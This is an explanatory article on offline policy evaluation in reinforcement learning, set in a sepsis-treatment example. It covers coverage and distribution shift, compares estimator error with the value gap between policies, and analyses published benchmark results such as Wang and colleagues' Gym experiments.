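# Can offline policy evaluation tell a good policy from a worse one when the data comes from weaker or random policies?

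## What is offline policy evaluation, and why does the source of the data matter?

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a policy, or decision rule, would perform, using only records of what happened under other policies. Many researchers call it off-policy evaluation, or OPE. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose consequences may appear much later.

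Suppose an intensive care unit has years of records on patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. The records show which patients lived and what doses their doctors gave them of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Somebody now proposes a new dosing rule, and the hospital wants to know whether more patients would survive under it. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, notes that trying such a rule on patients is rarely feasible because the risk to them is too high. The hospital therefore has to rely on its records, which contain outcomes only for the doses that doctors gave. Where the new rule would have chosen another dose, nobody observed what would have happened. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call such "what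 if" questions counterfactual queries and put them at the core of the difficulty.

The new rule can come from a person instead of a computer. In *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) mention doctors who have to judge a rule-of-thumb treatment plan. The doctors only have to learn how good the plan is.

### States, actions and value

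Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, describe sepsis treatment in the field's usual terms. The *state* summarizes the patient at one moment, here with 20 variables such as vital signs, laboratory measurements and the fluid given so far. Every four hours the doctor takes an *action*, one of 25 combinations of five vasopressor levels and five fluid levels. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, and here it arrives only at the end of the stay. A *policy*, written $\pi$, assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is one patient's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards.

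The mathematical model behind this, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the patient reached that state. This is only roughly true for real patients, since the 20 numbers describing the state leave out a good deal.

The *value* of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average:

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right]$$

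Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the usual starting states and all the random outcomes that can occur while $\pi$ chooses the actions. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, explains that a factor near 1 gives priority to long-term results such as survival, and a factor near 0 to quick physiological improvement.

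*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, a study of mechanical ventilation, used a reward of +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. Without discounting, a policy under which 80 per cent of patients survive has a value of 60, and one under which 85 per cent survive has a value of 70. The *value gap* is the difference between the two policies' values, here 10. The *target policy* is the one whose value the evaluator wants to know, and the *comparison policy* is a weaker one that the evaluator hopes to distinguish from it.

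One more quantity does much of the work in practice. The *Q-function*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Whoever knows it can read off the policy's value by averaging over the starting states, with $\pi$ choosing the first action. It also obeys a simple relation between one step and the next:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

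where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ is the action that the target policy would take there. The records supply $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$. They may contain no example at all of $\pi(s')$, because somebody else was choosing the actions.

### Estimating, ordering and choosing

An evaluator can use the same records to estimate the value of one policy, rank policies, or select the best from a pool. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separate tasks.

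Estimating a policy's value means getting a number close to the truth. Ordering two policies requires only the right sign of the difference, which can be easier. An estimator that puts both hospital policies 30 points too high still orders them correctly. But much smaller errors can reverse the order if they go in opposite directions. If the estimate for the better policy is 8 points too low and the estimate for the worse one is 8 points too high, the estimates are 62 and 68, and the hospital picks the wrong policy, even though each error is smaller than the 10-point gap between the true values.

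Often the comparison policy is the one that produced the data. The average recorded return (the total reward of a trajectory) then estimates its value directly, so only the target policy's value is seriously uncertain. However, we can no longer expect the errors in the two estimates to cancel, as they did when both estimates were 30 points too high.

According to Fu and colleagues, people commonly use offline evaluation to pick the best of many policies. For this purpose, the order among the bad candidates does not matter. But choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to select one that the estimator overrates, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. Pei and colleagues describe the same problem for single treatments, where maximising estimated value favours the doses that cannot be verified from the records.

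### Behaviour policy, distribution shift and coverage

The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the records. In a hospital, it is the combined habits of many doctors, which nobody has written down.

Every policy leads to its own pattern of states and actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe this pattern by an occupancy, $d^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The records have their own distribution, $d^{D}(s,a)$. *Distribution shift* is the difference between $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{D}$. It arises because the target policy picks other actions in familiar states, and those actions then lead to other states. For example, a rule that gives less fluid on the first day will, by the third day, have patients in conditions that the old ward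 seldom saw. In the extreme case, the target policy visits states about which the dataset holds no information, as Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) note in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

*Coverage* is the extent to which the data contains the states and actions that the target policy would reach. Jiang and Xie measure it by the worst ratio between the two distributions:

$$C_{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

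The ratio is 1 if the target policy itself produced the data, and infinite if the target policy ever reaches a state-action pair that the data lacks.

Good coverage and low shift are different properties of the data, though they are easy to confuse. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference using navigation as an example. The records have good coverage if they include movements from many different places, and low shift if they look like the target policy's own journeys.

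Data can cover every move the target policy makes even when few of the records show those moves. Suppose a robot works on a 10-by-10 grid and can try to move in four directions, which makes 400 combinations of cell and move. The target policy follows a fixed route of 18 moves from one corner to the opposite corner. The data contain a million moves, 2,500 for each combination, so coverage is complete and $C_{\pi}$ is about 22 (400 divided by 18, ignoring discounting). But only 45,000 of the records, or 4.5 per cent, show a move that the target policy would make.

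Whether this does any harm depends on the method. An evaluator who keeps a separate average for each of the 400 combinations has plenty of data for all 18 that matter. With 20 continuous measurements per patient, the evaluator can't keep separate averages and has to fit one formula to all the records together. On the robot's floor, more than 95 per cent of the records used to fit that formula would be of moves that the target policy never makes. Wang and colleagues therefore use a stricter idea of shift. They compare the recorded states and actions with those that would come one step later if the target policy took over, because a value update estimates the value of the former from the value of the latter.

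How much coverage an evaluator needs also depends on the task. Data that covers what a policy does is enough, in principle, to estimate that policy's value, and comparing two policies requires such coverage for both. Yin and colleagues list coverage assumptions from the strongest, in which the data includes every reachable state with every action, to the weakest, in which it need only include what one optimal policy would do. They note that evaluating many policies at once requires the strongest assumption.

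Estimators also differ in whether they need the data to cover individual states and actions or whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie give the smallest possible example, with one state, two actions, and a behaviour policy that flips a coin. Suppose an episode lasts 20 decisions and the target policy always chooses "left". About half of the records show "left", so even a modest dataset is enough to estimate what that action yields. But the coin comes up "left" 20 times in a row in only about one episode in a million, so the data will hardly ever include a whole trajectory that matches the target policy.

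### Random data and data from a weak policy

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes datasets as ranging from records of an expert to uniform coverage of all states and actions. Random behaviour does not generally give uniform coverage, and a small change to the coin example shows why.

Suppose each "left" now leads to a new state, and a single "right" ends the episode. The target policy still goes left 20 times and passes through all 20 states. The coin-flipping policy ends half of its episodes at the first choice. Out of a million random episodes, about 244 reach the thirteenth choice, and about two reach the twentieth. The actions are as random as before, but most of the data now comes from the early states, and almost none comes from the later states that the target policy visits. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) notes that a fully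 random policy covers the actions very well, but only in the states it can reach. For example, random joint movements make a simulated walking robot fall over almost at once, so the data contains many falls and almost no steady walking.

Data from a weak policy has a different gap. Suppose a policy goes left twelve times and then always goes right. All of its million episodes reach the thirteenth choice, compared with 244 from the random policy. But none of them shows what happens after going left at that point, whereas about 122 of the random episodes do. The gap is most extreme for a deterministic policy like this one, which always takes the same action in the same state, because the data then shows only one action for each state. More episodes from this policy would never fill the gap. More random episodes would slowly fill the gap in the random data, although the number needed doubles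 with each further step.

Real weak policies are usually less rigid than that. Doctors disagree, and a mediocre ward's records contain some departures from its usual practice, most of them small. *D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of datasets for this kind of research, treats narrow data as a separate problem and lists human demonstrations as another source of it.

The number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset can be a misleading measure of its coverage. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a paper on job scheduling, uses this measure but notes that it does not establish whether there is enough data around the states that a high-quality policy uses. Among the paper's datasets, the one with the densest local data had only about half as many distinct pairs as the random one.

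### The families of estimators

*Fitted value functions* are the most direct approach. The evaluator learns the Q-function from the records by regression and uses it to estimate the target policy's value. The standard method, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), repeats the regression many times, each time fitting the reward plus the previous estimate at the next state. Wang and colleagues call this method fitted Q-iteration (FQI). Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) solves the linear version in one step.

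*Learned simulators* also start from regression, but the evaluator fits a model of how states change and which rewards follow, then runs the target policy inside it. *EHR-MPC* (2026) does this for sepsis with a simulated patient, and the estimate is only as accurate as the simulation. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) groups learned simulators with fitted value functions as "direct methods".

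*Importance sampling* reweights the recorded outcomes according to how likely each one is under the target policy relative to the behaviour policy, without fitting a value function. The evaluator must know or estimate the probability that the behaviour policy chose each action. Many organisations cannot log these probabilities, for instance when a machine-learning system and hand-written business rules decide together.

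*Hybrids* combine reweighting with a fitted value function. The best known is the doubly robust estimator, which Jiang and Li (2015) extended from single decisions to sequences of decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the fitted values to reduce the variance of the reweighted average, and it has no systematic error if either the behaviour policy's probabilities or the fitted values are right.

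## Which measures show whether an estimator can separate two policies?

Researchers often judge these estimators by how far each policy's estimated value is from its true value. An evaluator who wants to tell two policies apart also needs to know how far apart their true values are. An error of 12 points in each estimate can't reverse the order of two policies that differ by 50 points, but it can if they differ by 20.

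### Comparing the error with the gap

Let $V_1$ be the true value of the better policy, $V_2$ that of the worse one, and $\Delta=V_1-V_2$ the value gap. The estimates are $V_1+e_1$ and $V_2+e_2$, where an error $e$ is positive if the estimate is too high. The better policy gets the higher estimate when $V_1+e_1>V_2+e_2$, which is the same as

$$e_2-e_1<\Delta$$

This condition is exact and depends only on the difference between the two errors. In the earlier hospital example, where the gap was 10 points, the order was right when both estimates were 30 points too high, because $e_2-e_1$ was zero, but wrong when the errors were only 8 points in opposite directions, because $e_2-e_1$ was 16.

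So the size of a single error does not determine whether the estimator orders the two policies correctly, but small enough errors guarantee that it does. If both errors are smaller than half the gap, their difference must be smaller than the gap, and the order is right. If the weaker policy produced the data, $e_2$ is close to zero, so the other error only needs to be smaller than the gap.

In that case, only an underestimate of the better policy can reverse the order. But the evaluator doesn't know in advance that the new policy is the better one. If it is worse than the policy that produced the data, an overestimate of its value can reverse the order.

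Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* that ranking policies is easier than evaluating them, because accurate evaluation implies a correct ranking, while a correct ranking doesn't need accurate evaluation. They are right that a ranking can be correct without accurate estimates, but accurate estimates guarantee a correct ranking only if each is off by less than half the difference between the two policies' true values.

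### What it means for the error to exceed the gap

An estimator's error varies from one dataset to the next, so researchers usually summarise it with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Wang and colleagues compare the RMSE for the target policy with the value gap. They count a comparison as a failure if the RMSE is larger than the gap, and say the gap should ideally be at least twice the RMSE.

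How often an estimator ranks two policies wrongly depends on how the gap between their values compares with its RMSE. Suppose the evaluator knows the weaker policy's value, and the error in the better policy's estimate is normally distributed around zero. The estimator then ranks the policies wrongly about 16 per cent of the time if the gap equals the RMSE, about 2 per cent if the gap is twice the RMSE, and 42 per cent, little better than chance, if the gap is a fifth of the RMSE. If the evaluator has to estimate both values, with independent errors of the same size, the 16 and 2 per cent become 24 and 8 per cent.

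An estimator whose RMSE is slightly larger than the gap between two policies' values therefore still gives some information about which policy is better, though few hospitals would accept a one-in-six chance of choosing the wrong one.

The model assumes that the errors are random. In general, the squared RMSE is the variance plus the squared bias, where the bias is the average error over many datasets. Suppose the better policy's true advantage is 20 and the RMSE of 30 is all bias. The order is right every time if the estimator always puts that policy 30 too high and wrong every time if it always puts it 30 too low, even though the RMSE is the same in both cases.

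Wang and colleagues also average the squared errors over many starting states. If the estimate is 30 too high in one starting state and 30 too low in another, the RMSE is 30, even though the errors cancel in the policy's overall value. Their RMSE can therefore be larger than the error in the overall value, but not smaller, so the test is somewhat strict.

### When the two errors move together

The two estimates usually come from the same records, so their errors are seldom independent. For random errors, the variance of the estimated difference is

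$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_1-\hat V_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_1)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat V_1,\hat V_2)$$

The covariance is positive if the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of 15 and the true gap between the policies is 20. If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of about 21, and the estimates rank the policies in the wrong order 17 per cent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to 6.7 and the ranking is wrong about once in 700 datasets, even though neither estimate is more accurate than before.

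The two estimates are correlated because both use the same patient records. If unusually many of those patients happened to recover, both estimates go up. The more often the two policies would choose the same actions, the stronger the correlation.

Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, build estimators around this fact. They work on recommendation, where each decision stands alone: a user arrives, the system shows an item, and the user clicks or doesn't. Their basic estimator averages the following quantity over all the records:

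$$\frac{\pi_t(a\mid x)-\pi_p(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\;r$$

Here $x$ describes the user, $a$ is the item shown and $r$ is the reward. The three probabilities are the chances that the target policy, the comparison policy and the behaviour policy would show that item. If the target and comparison policies give it the same probability, the record contributes zero, whatever the reward.

The estimated difference between the two policies has a lower variance than the target policy's estimate alone if the variance of the comparison policy's estimate is less than twice the covariance of the two estimates. When both estimates have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5. Estimating both policies from the same records then gives a more precise difference than estimating only the target policy and knowing the comparison policy's value exactly. In the example above, the standard deviation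 would be 6.7 instead of 15.

Jeunen and Ustimenko reduce the variance further by subtracting a constant from every reward. This doesn't change the estimate on average, because each policy's probabilities add up to one, so the weights used to estimate the difference have an expected value of zero. In a finite dataset, the weights don't average exactly zero, and large rewards magnify the resulting error. The variance is lowest when the constant is $\mathbb{E}[w^2r]/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, where $w$ is the weight on a record.

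In simulations with 5 to 15 items and between 800 and 1.6 million records, paired estimators detected the difference between two policies more often than separate ones, and the paired version with the best constant detected it most often. However, pairing alone does not correct a wrong ranking, because the basic paired formula gives exactly the same number as subtracting two ordinary importance-sampling estimates made from the same records.

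The improvement is in the confidence interval. Computing a separate interval for each policy and checking whether they overlap ignores the covariance between the two estimates. In another simulation, where the true difference was only 0.005, the separate intervals overlapped in every setting that Jeunen and Ustimenko tried.

These results apply to single decisions with known behaviour probabilities. Over a 20-step treatment, the importance weight is a product of 20 ratios, and a record drops out of the comparison only if both policies give the whole sequence the same probability. Fitted Q-evaluation fits a separate Q-function for each policy, and the two fits may be wrong in different directions.

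### Five policies and three estimators

Researchers use several measures to evaluate estimators on more than two policies, and these measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a hospital has five candidate policies, and its current policy has a value of 75. The table gives the candidates' true values and the estimates from three invented estimators.

| Policy | True value | Low estimator | Close estimator | Erratic estimator |
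|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 88 | 105 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 92 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 35 | 76 | 45 |
| D | 60 | 15 | 54 | 65 |
| E | 20 | −15 | 25 | 70 |

*Absolute error* is the distance between estimate and truth, $|\hat V-V|$, averaged here over the five policies. Fu and colleagues prefer it to squared error because a few extreme estimates affect it less. The RMSE here also averages over policies instead of over repeated datasets.

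*Rank correlation* compares the estimated order with the true order. For each of the $N$ policies, let $d_i$ be the difference between its true rank and its estimated rank. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a complete reversal, and about 0 on average for a random order. The close estimator swaps A and B, so the squared rank differences add up to 2, and $\rho=1-12/120=0.9$.

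The formula for $\rho$ has to use ranks. Fu and colleagues describe a correlation between rankings, but their printed formula uses the values themselves, which would make it an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The two can differ a lot when an estimate diverges. If the low estimator put policy A at a million instead of 60, the order would still be perfect and $\rho$ would still be 1, but the Pearson correlation would be only about 0.64. Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues (2023) print the version with ranks in *SCOPE-RL*, a software library for offline evaluation.

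*Regret@k* is the value of the best policy in the whole set minus the value of the best policy among the $k$ with the highest estimates:

$$\text{Regret@}k=\max_{\text{all}}V-\max_{\text{top }k}V$$

An evaluator who relies on the close estimator picks B, which is worth 80, over A, which is worth 100, so regret@1 is 20. The estimator's top two policies include A, so regret@2 is zero.

*Type I and Type II error rates* apply when a policy has to pass a threshold, here the current policy's value of 75. Kiyohara and colleagues define the Type I rate as the share of truly inadequate policies whose estimated values pass the threshold, and the Type II rate as the share of truly adequate policies whose estimated values fail it. The close estimator gives C a value of 76 when its true value is 70, so one of the three inadequate policies passes.

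| Measure | Low estimator | Close estimator | Erratic estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 39 | 8.2 | 27 |
| RMSE | 39.2 | 8.8 | 33.7 |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Regret@1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Regret@2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type I error rate | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Type II error rate | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The close estimator has by far the smallest errors, but it is the only one that leads the hospital to choose the wrong policy. The average error does not show whether an estimator errs in the same direction for both policies or in opposite directions, which is what matters for ranking them.

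The low estimator ranks the policies in the correct order, but all of its estimates fall below the threshold, so every policy would be rejected. If the same estimator put the current policy at, say, 37, the hospital could fix this by using 37 as the threshold, because A and B would score above it and the others below.

In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) used data from a random policy to estimate the values of 96 policies in a simulation of sepsis treatment, where values range from −1 to 1. A learned simulator scored almost all of the policies close to 0, well below their true values, but its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.66 with those values. Tang and Wiens left squared error out of their results because choosing a policy only requires scores that rise and fall with the true values.

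Rank correlation doesn't measure how much value a ranking mistake loses. Swapping A and B gives the same correlation as swapping C and D, 0.9, but if the hospital only wants the best policy, the first swap loses 20 points and the second loses nothing. Regret, in contrast, depends only on the policy ranked first. The erratic estimator has a regret of zero because it finds the best policy, even though it ranks the other four in exactly the reverse order.

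Regret@k depends only on the best of the $k$ selected policies, so a low value is easier to achieve as $k$ grows. In Tang and Wiens's simulation, a hybrid estimator sometimes had a regret@1 above 0.5, but its regret@5 was close to zero. A low regret@5 is useful if a hospital can try out five policies and keep the best, but not if it can adopt only one and has no way of testing it first.

Trying out several policies can do harm that regret doesn't measure, so Kiyohara and colleagues also report the worst policy among the top $k$. If the hospital tests three policies, regret@3 is zero for both the close and the erratic estimator. But the worst of the close estimator's three is C, at 70, whereas testing the erratic estimator's three would expose patients to E, at 20.

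To combine gain and risk, Kiyohara and colleagues divide the best selected policy's advantage over the behaviour policy by the standard deviation of the selected policies' true values. If the hospital's current policy produced the data, this ratio is 2.0 for the close estimator and 0.8 for the erratic one.

The Type I and Type II rates do not measure how far a policy is from the threshold. Accepting C, which falls 5 points short, counts the same as accepting E, which falls 55 points short.

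Measures computed over a set of policies also depend on which policies are in it. Jin and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the best and worst values in the set, to compare tasks with different reward scales. For the close estimator this gives 20/80, or 0.25. Adding a policy worth −300 would reduce it to 0.05, even though the hospital would still lose 20 points. Rank correlation also tends to rise when the set includes a few obviously bad policies. A high score on a widely spread set is therefore weak evidence that an estimator can separate two policies that are close in value.

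With two policies, most of these measures show only whether the estimator ranked them correctly. Rank correlation is either 1 or −1, and regret@1 is either zero or the full difference between the policies' values. To learn more, a researcher has to repeat the comparison on many datasets and count how often the order is right.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten policies each have a true value of 75, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 15. Each estimate is unbiased, but the evaluator picks the highest, which usually has a large positive error.

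A single error stays below 1.5 standard deviations with a probability of 0.933. All ten do so with a probability of $0.933^{10}$, or about one half. So in half of all datasets the winner's estimate is more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. Its average error is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx\approx 1.54$$

standard deviations, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The winner therefore appears to be worth about 98, an improvement of 23 points that doesn't exist. With 96 equally good candidates, the overstatement would be about 2.5 standard deviations.

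Errors that all the candidates share do not add to this overstatement. If the errors of every pair of policies have a correlation of 0.9, the overstatement for ten policies falls from 23 points to about 7. It also shrinks if one policy is far better than the rest, because that policy would rank first even without a favorable error.

The effect is worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisiest are the most likely to rank highest. These are often the estimates for policies that differ most from the behaviour policy, since the data contains the least information about them.

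### A test with real students

In *HOPE*, Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2023) could check such choices against how much students actually learned, because students had used all four policies being compared. The policies controlled a computer tutor that taught probability to university students. They decided whether a student should solve the next problem alone, solve it with the tutor or study a worked solution. Three of the policies came from reinforcement learning, and the fourth came from an expert.

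The best policy had an average learning gain of 0.167 and the expert's policy 0.054, a gap of 0.113. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean absolute error of 0.10, nearly as large as the gap, and selected the wrong policy. Ordinary importance sampling had an error of 6.42 and selected the same wrong policy. Gao and colleagues' own method, which first reconstructs the missing rewards for each step, had an error of 0.03 and selected the best policy. But this was a single test with only four policies.

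The paper also gives a rank correlation of −0.8 for fitted Q-evaluation and 0.8 for importance sampling, which is impossible if both rank the same wrong policy first. With four policies, a correlation of 0.8 means the estimated order differs from the true order by one swap of neighbouring policies, so the policy wrongly ranked first must be the second best. Any order that starts with the second-best policy has a correlation of at least −0.4, which rules out the −0.8 for fitted Q-evaluation. At least one of the printed entries must be wrong.

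Gao and colleagues also tested whether the selected policy was significantly better than the expert's, by resampling the recorded episodes many times and recalculating the estimates each time. Of nine standard estimators, one gave all the policies the same value. The other eight each selected a policy that was not the best but was significantly better than the expert's according to the test, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000. These eight estimators selected two policies between them, and neither differed significantly from the expert's among the real students (p-values of 0.54 and 0.84). Resampling shows how much an estimate depends on which episodes were recorded, but it can't reveal a bias that is the same in every resample.

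## What happened when the error was compared with the value gap?

In 2021, Wang and colleagues found that the error was usually larger than the value gap. They used six simulated tasks from Gym, OpenAI's collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. In the other four, Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, a jointed body has to move forward by applying forces at its joints.

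### How the experiment worked

For each task, Wang and colleagues first trained a policy by letting it try out actions in a simulator. They used deep Q-learning (DQN) for CartPole and MountainCar, which have only a few possible actions, and TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, for the other four. They used the final policy as the target policy.

Both algorithms also train a neural network to predict values. Its last hidden layer turns each state and action into a list of numbers, called features, and the network's prediction is a weighted sum of them. Wang and colleagues kept these features fixed, so FQE only had to fit the weights. Because the network had already learned to predict values for this policy, some weighted sum of the features should come close to the true Q-function.

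Wang and colleagues then collected a million steps of data from the target policy. They added either 0.5, 1 or 2 million steps of random behaviour, or a million steps from one of four weaker policies saved earlier in training. They kept all of the target policy's own data in every mixture.

Wang and colleagues ran FQE and LSTD on the result. Each method has one setting here, the strength of a penalty on large weights (regularisation). They tried five strengths, from 0.1 down to 0.00000001, and reported the one with the smallest true error, which an evaluator can't identify without already knowing the policy's true value.

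They repeated the procedure five times, training a new policy and a new network each time. They computed the RMSE over 100 test states, each sampled at random from the first 100 steps of a different target-policy trajectory.

### Random data made the estimates worse

The table gives the RMSE of LSTD on the four tasks with continuous actions, along with the average true value of the test states.

| Task | Average value | Target-policy data only | + 0.5 million random | + 1 million random | + 2 million random |
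|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 411.77 | 44.03 | 48.05 | 57.90 | 72.80 |
| HalfCheetah | 1053.71 | 24.86 | 27.54 | 30.14 | 36.66 |
| Hopper | 321.42 | 2.18 | 9.38 | 13.18 | 16.86 |
| Walker2d | 336.64 | 13.88 | 32.73 | 45.61 | 67.78 |

The error rose with every addition of random data. It grew nearly eightfold on Hopper and almost fivefold on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the rise was small compared with the variation between repetitions, whose standard deviation was 21 with the most random data.

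The largest Hopper error is about 5 per cent of the average value, and the largest Walker2d error is about 20 per cent. Even a 5 per cent error matters for Hopper, because the weaker policies were all within 7 per cent of the target policy's value.

FQE also generally became less accurate, whether it used a neural network's features or random ones. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the inputs and need no training. They adjusted these features until FQE did reasonably well on the target policy's data alone, but adding random data again generally raised the error. Random features are known to work reasonably well when a policy learns by trial and error, so offline evaluation may need better features than trial-and-error learning does.

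The penalty on large weights also mattered more when the data included random behaviour. On Walker2d, changing the penalty's strength then changed the error substantially. The published errors are for the best of the five strengths, so an evaluator who has to guess the strength should expect larger ones.

Using new networks in each repetition could explain some of the variation in the results. To check, Wang and colleagues kept the policy and features fixed and ran FQE on five random subsets, each a tenth of the data. The estimates could still vary widely, and they generally varied more when the data included more random behaviour.

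### The errors and the gaps

For the datasets that included a weaker policy, Wang and colleagues compared FQE's error in evaluating the target policy with the true value gap between the target and weaker policies. Each cell gives the RMSE first and the gap second. The four weaker policies are numbered from best (1) to worst (4).

| Weaker policy | Ant | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Hopper | MountainCar | Walker2d |
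|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | >1000 / 26.18 | 6.58 / 4.18 | 35.54 / 118.29 | 36.22 / −4.84 | 1.46 / 0.74 | 121.35 / 5.28 |
| Policy 2 | >1000 / 35.07 | >1000 / 7.04 | 36.45 / 166.31 | 35.54 / −4.37 | 2.19 / 1.54 | >1000 / 34.48 |
| Policy 3 | >1000 / 145.83 | 9.16 / 8.10 | 36.81 / 346.05 | 165.11 / 5.97 | 2.43 / 2.64 | 43.47 / 35.30 |
| Policy 4 | >1000 / 146.15 | 15.08 / 12.86 | 86.31 / 482.80 | >1000 / 17.43 | >1000 / 3.98 | >1000 / 107.93 |

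The RMSE is smaller than the gap in 5 of the 24 cells. Four of these are the HalfCheetah cells, where the gap is between three and nine times the RMSE. The fifth is MountainCar with policy 3, where the two are almost equal. Only in the HalfCheetah cells is the gap at least twice the RMSE, as Wang and colleagues would like it to be.

FQE distinguishes the HalfCheetah policies well because their values are far apart, not because its estimates are unusually accurate there. The RMSE is 35.54 both for HalfCheetah with policy 1 and for Hopper with policy 2, but the value gap is 118 for HalfCheetah and about 4, in the wrong direction, for Hopper.

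The errors also don't vary consistently with the quality of the weaker policy. On Walker2d, data from policy 3 gave an error of 43, while data from the much better policy 1 gave 121 and data from policy 2 gave more than 1,000. So an evaluator can't assume that data from a policy nearly as good as the one being evaluated will give a small error.

The same gaps give a rough idea of how random data affects a comparison. The four tasks with LSTD results have 16 pairs of target and weaker policies. Ignoring the gap's sign, LSTD's error was smaller than the gap for 13 pairs with only target-policy data, 10 with half a million random steps added, and 8 with one or two million added. With data from the weaker policies, FQE's error was smaller than the gap for 4 of the same 16 pairs.

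The estimator differs too, so this doesn't show that random data is less harmful than data from weaker policies. Wang and colleagues published LSTD results only for the random data. The count also favors LSTD, because the random datasets contain nothing from the weaker policy. An evaluator would have to estimate that policy's value as well, and that estimate would have its own error.

LSTD could not reliably distinguish some pairs of policies even when it used only the target policy's own data. Its error on Ant was 44, which is larger than two of the four Ant value gaps.

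### How often would the order be wrong?

Wang and colleagues estimated only the target policy's value and did not rank the policies by estimated value. Their results therefore show how large the error was, but not how often the estimates would put the policies in the wrong order.

In six of the 19 cells that fail, the RMSE is less than twice the gap. In one of them, Walker2d with policy 3, the RMSE is 43.47 and the gap is 35.30. If the errors were normally distributed around zero and the evaluator knew the weaker policy's value, the estimates would rank the two policies correctly about 79 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, the rate for the other five cells is between 69 and 81 per cent. These rates are too low for choosing a treatment, but clearly better than chance.

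In four more cells, three on Hopper and one on Walker2d, the gap is so small relative to the error that the estimated order of the policies would be little better than chance. Two of the Hopper gaps are negative, so the supposedly weaker policy had a slightly higher value. A negative gap can never exceed an RMSE, so these cells count as failures however good the estimate is. They would fail even if the sign were ignored, since an error of 36 is far larger than a difference of 5.

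The Hopper gaps are this small because of discounting. From policy 1 to policy 4, the total reward falls from 3,520 to 1,125, but the discounted value falls only from 267 to 246. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of an immediate one, so a policy that hops well for a few hundred steps and then falls over loses little value. The gaps would be much larger if measured in total reward, but the errors would probably grow too, because distant rewards would count in full.

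The remaining nine cells, with errors above 1,000, are much harder to excuse. The RMSE pools five repetitions, so one very bad estimate could produce such a figure even if the other four were accurate. In CartPole, the reward is 1 per step and no discounted value can exceed 100, so an evaluator would reject an estimate in the thousands and be left without a usable one. If the error were a huge overestimate, the target policy would correctly rank first, but a bad policy with the same error would also rank first.

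The gaps are inexact because Wang and colleagues measured them with 100 trajectories. Adding each gap to the weaker policy's published value should give the target policy's value, so the four sums for each task should match, but they range from 343 to 386 for Ant and from 768 to 853 for HalfCheetah. Using the average of the four HalfCheetah sums as the target policy's value would shrink the smallest gap from 118 to about 72, which is still twice the RMSE.

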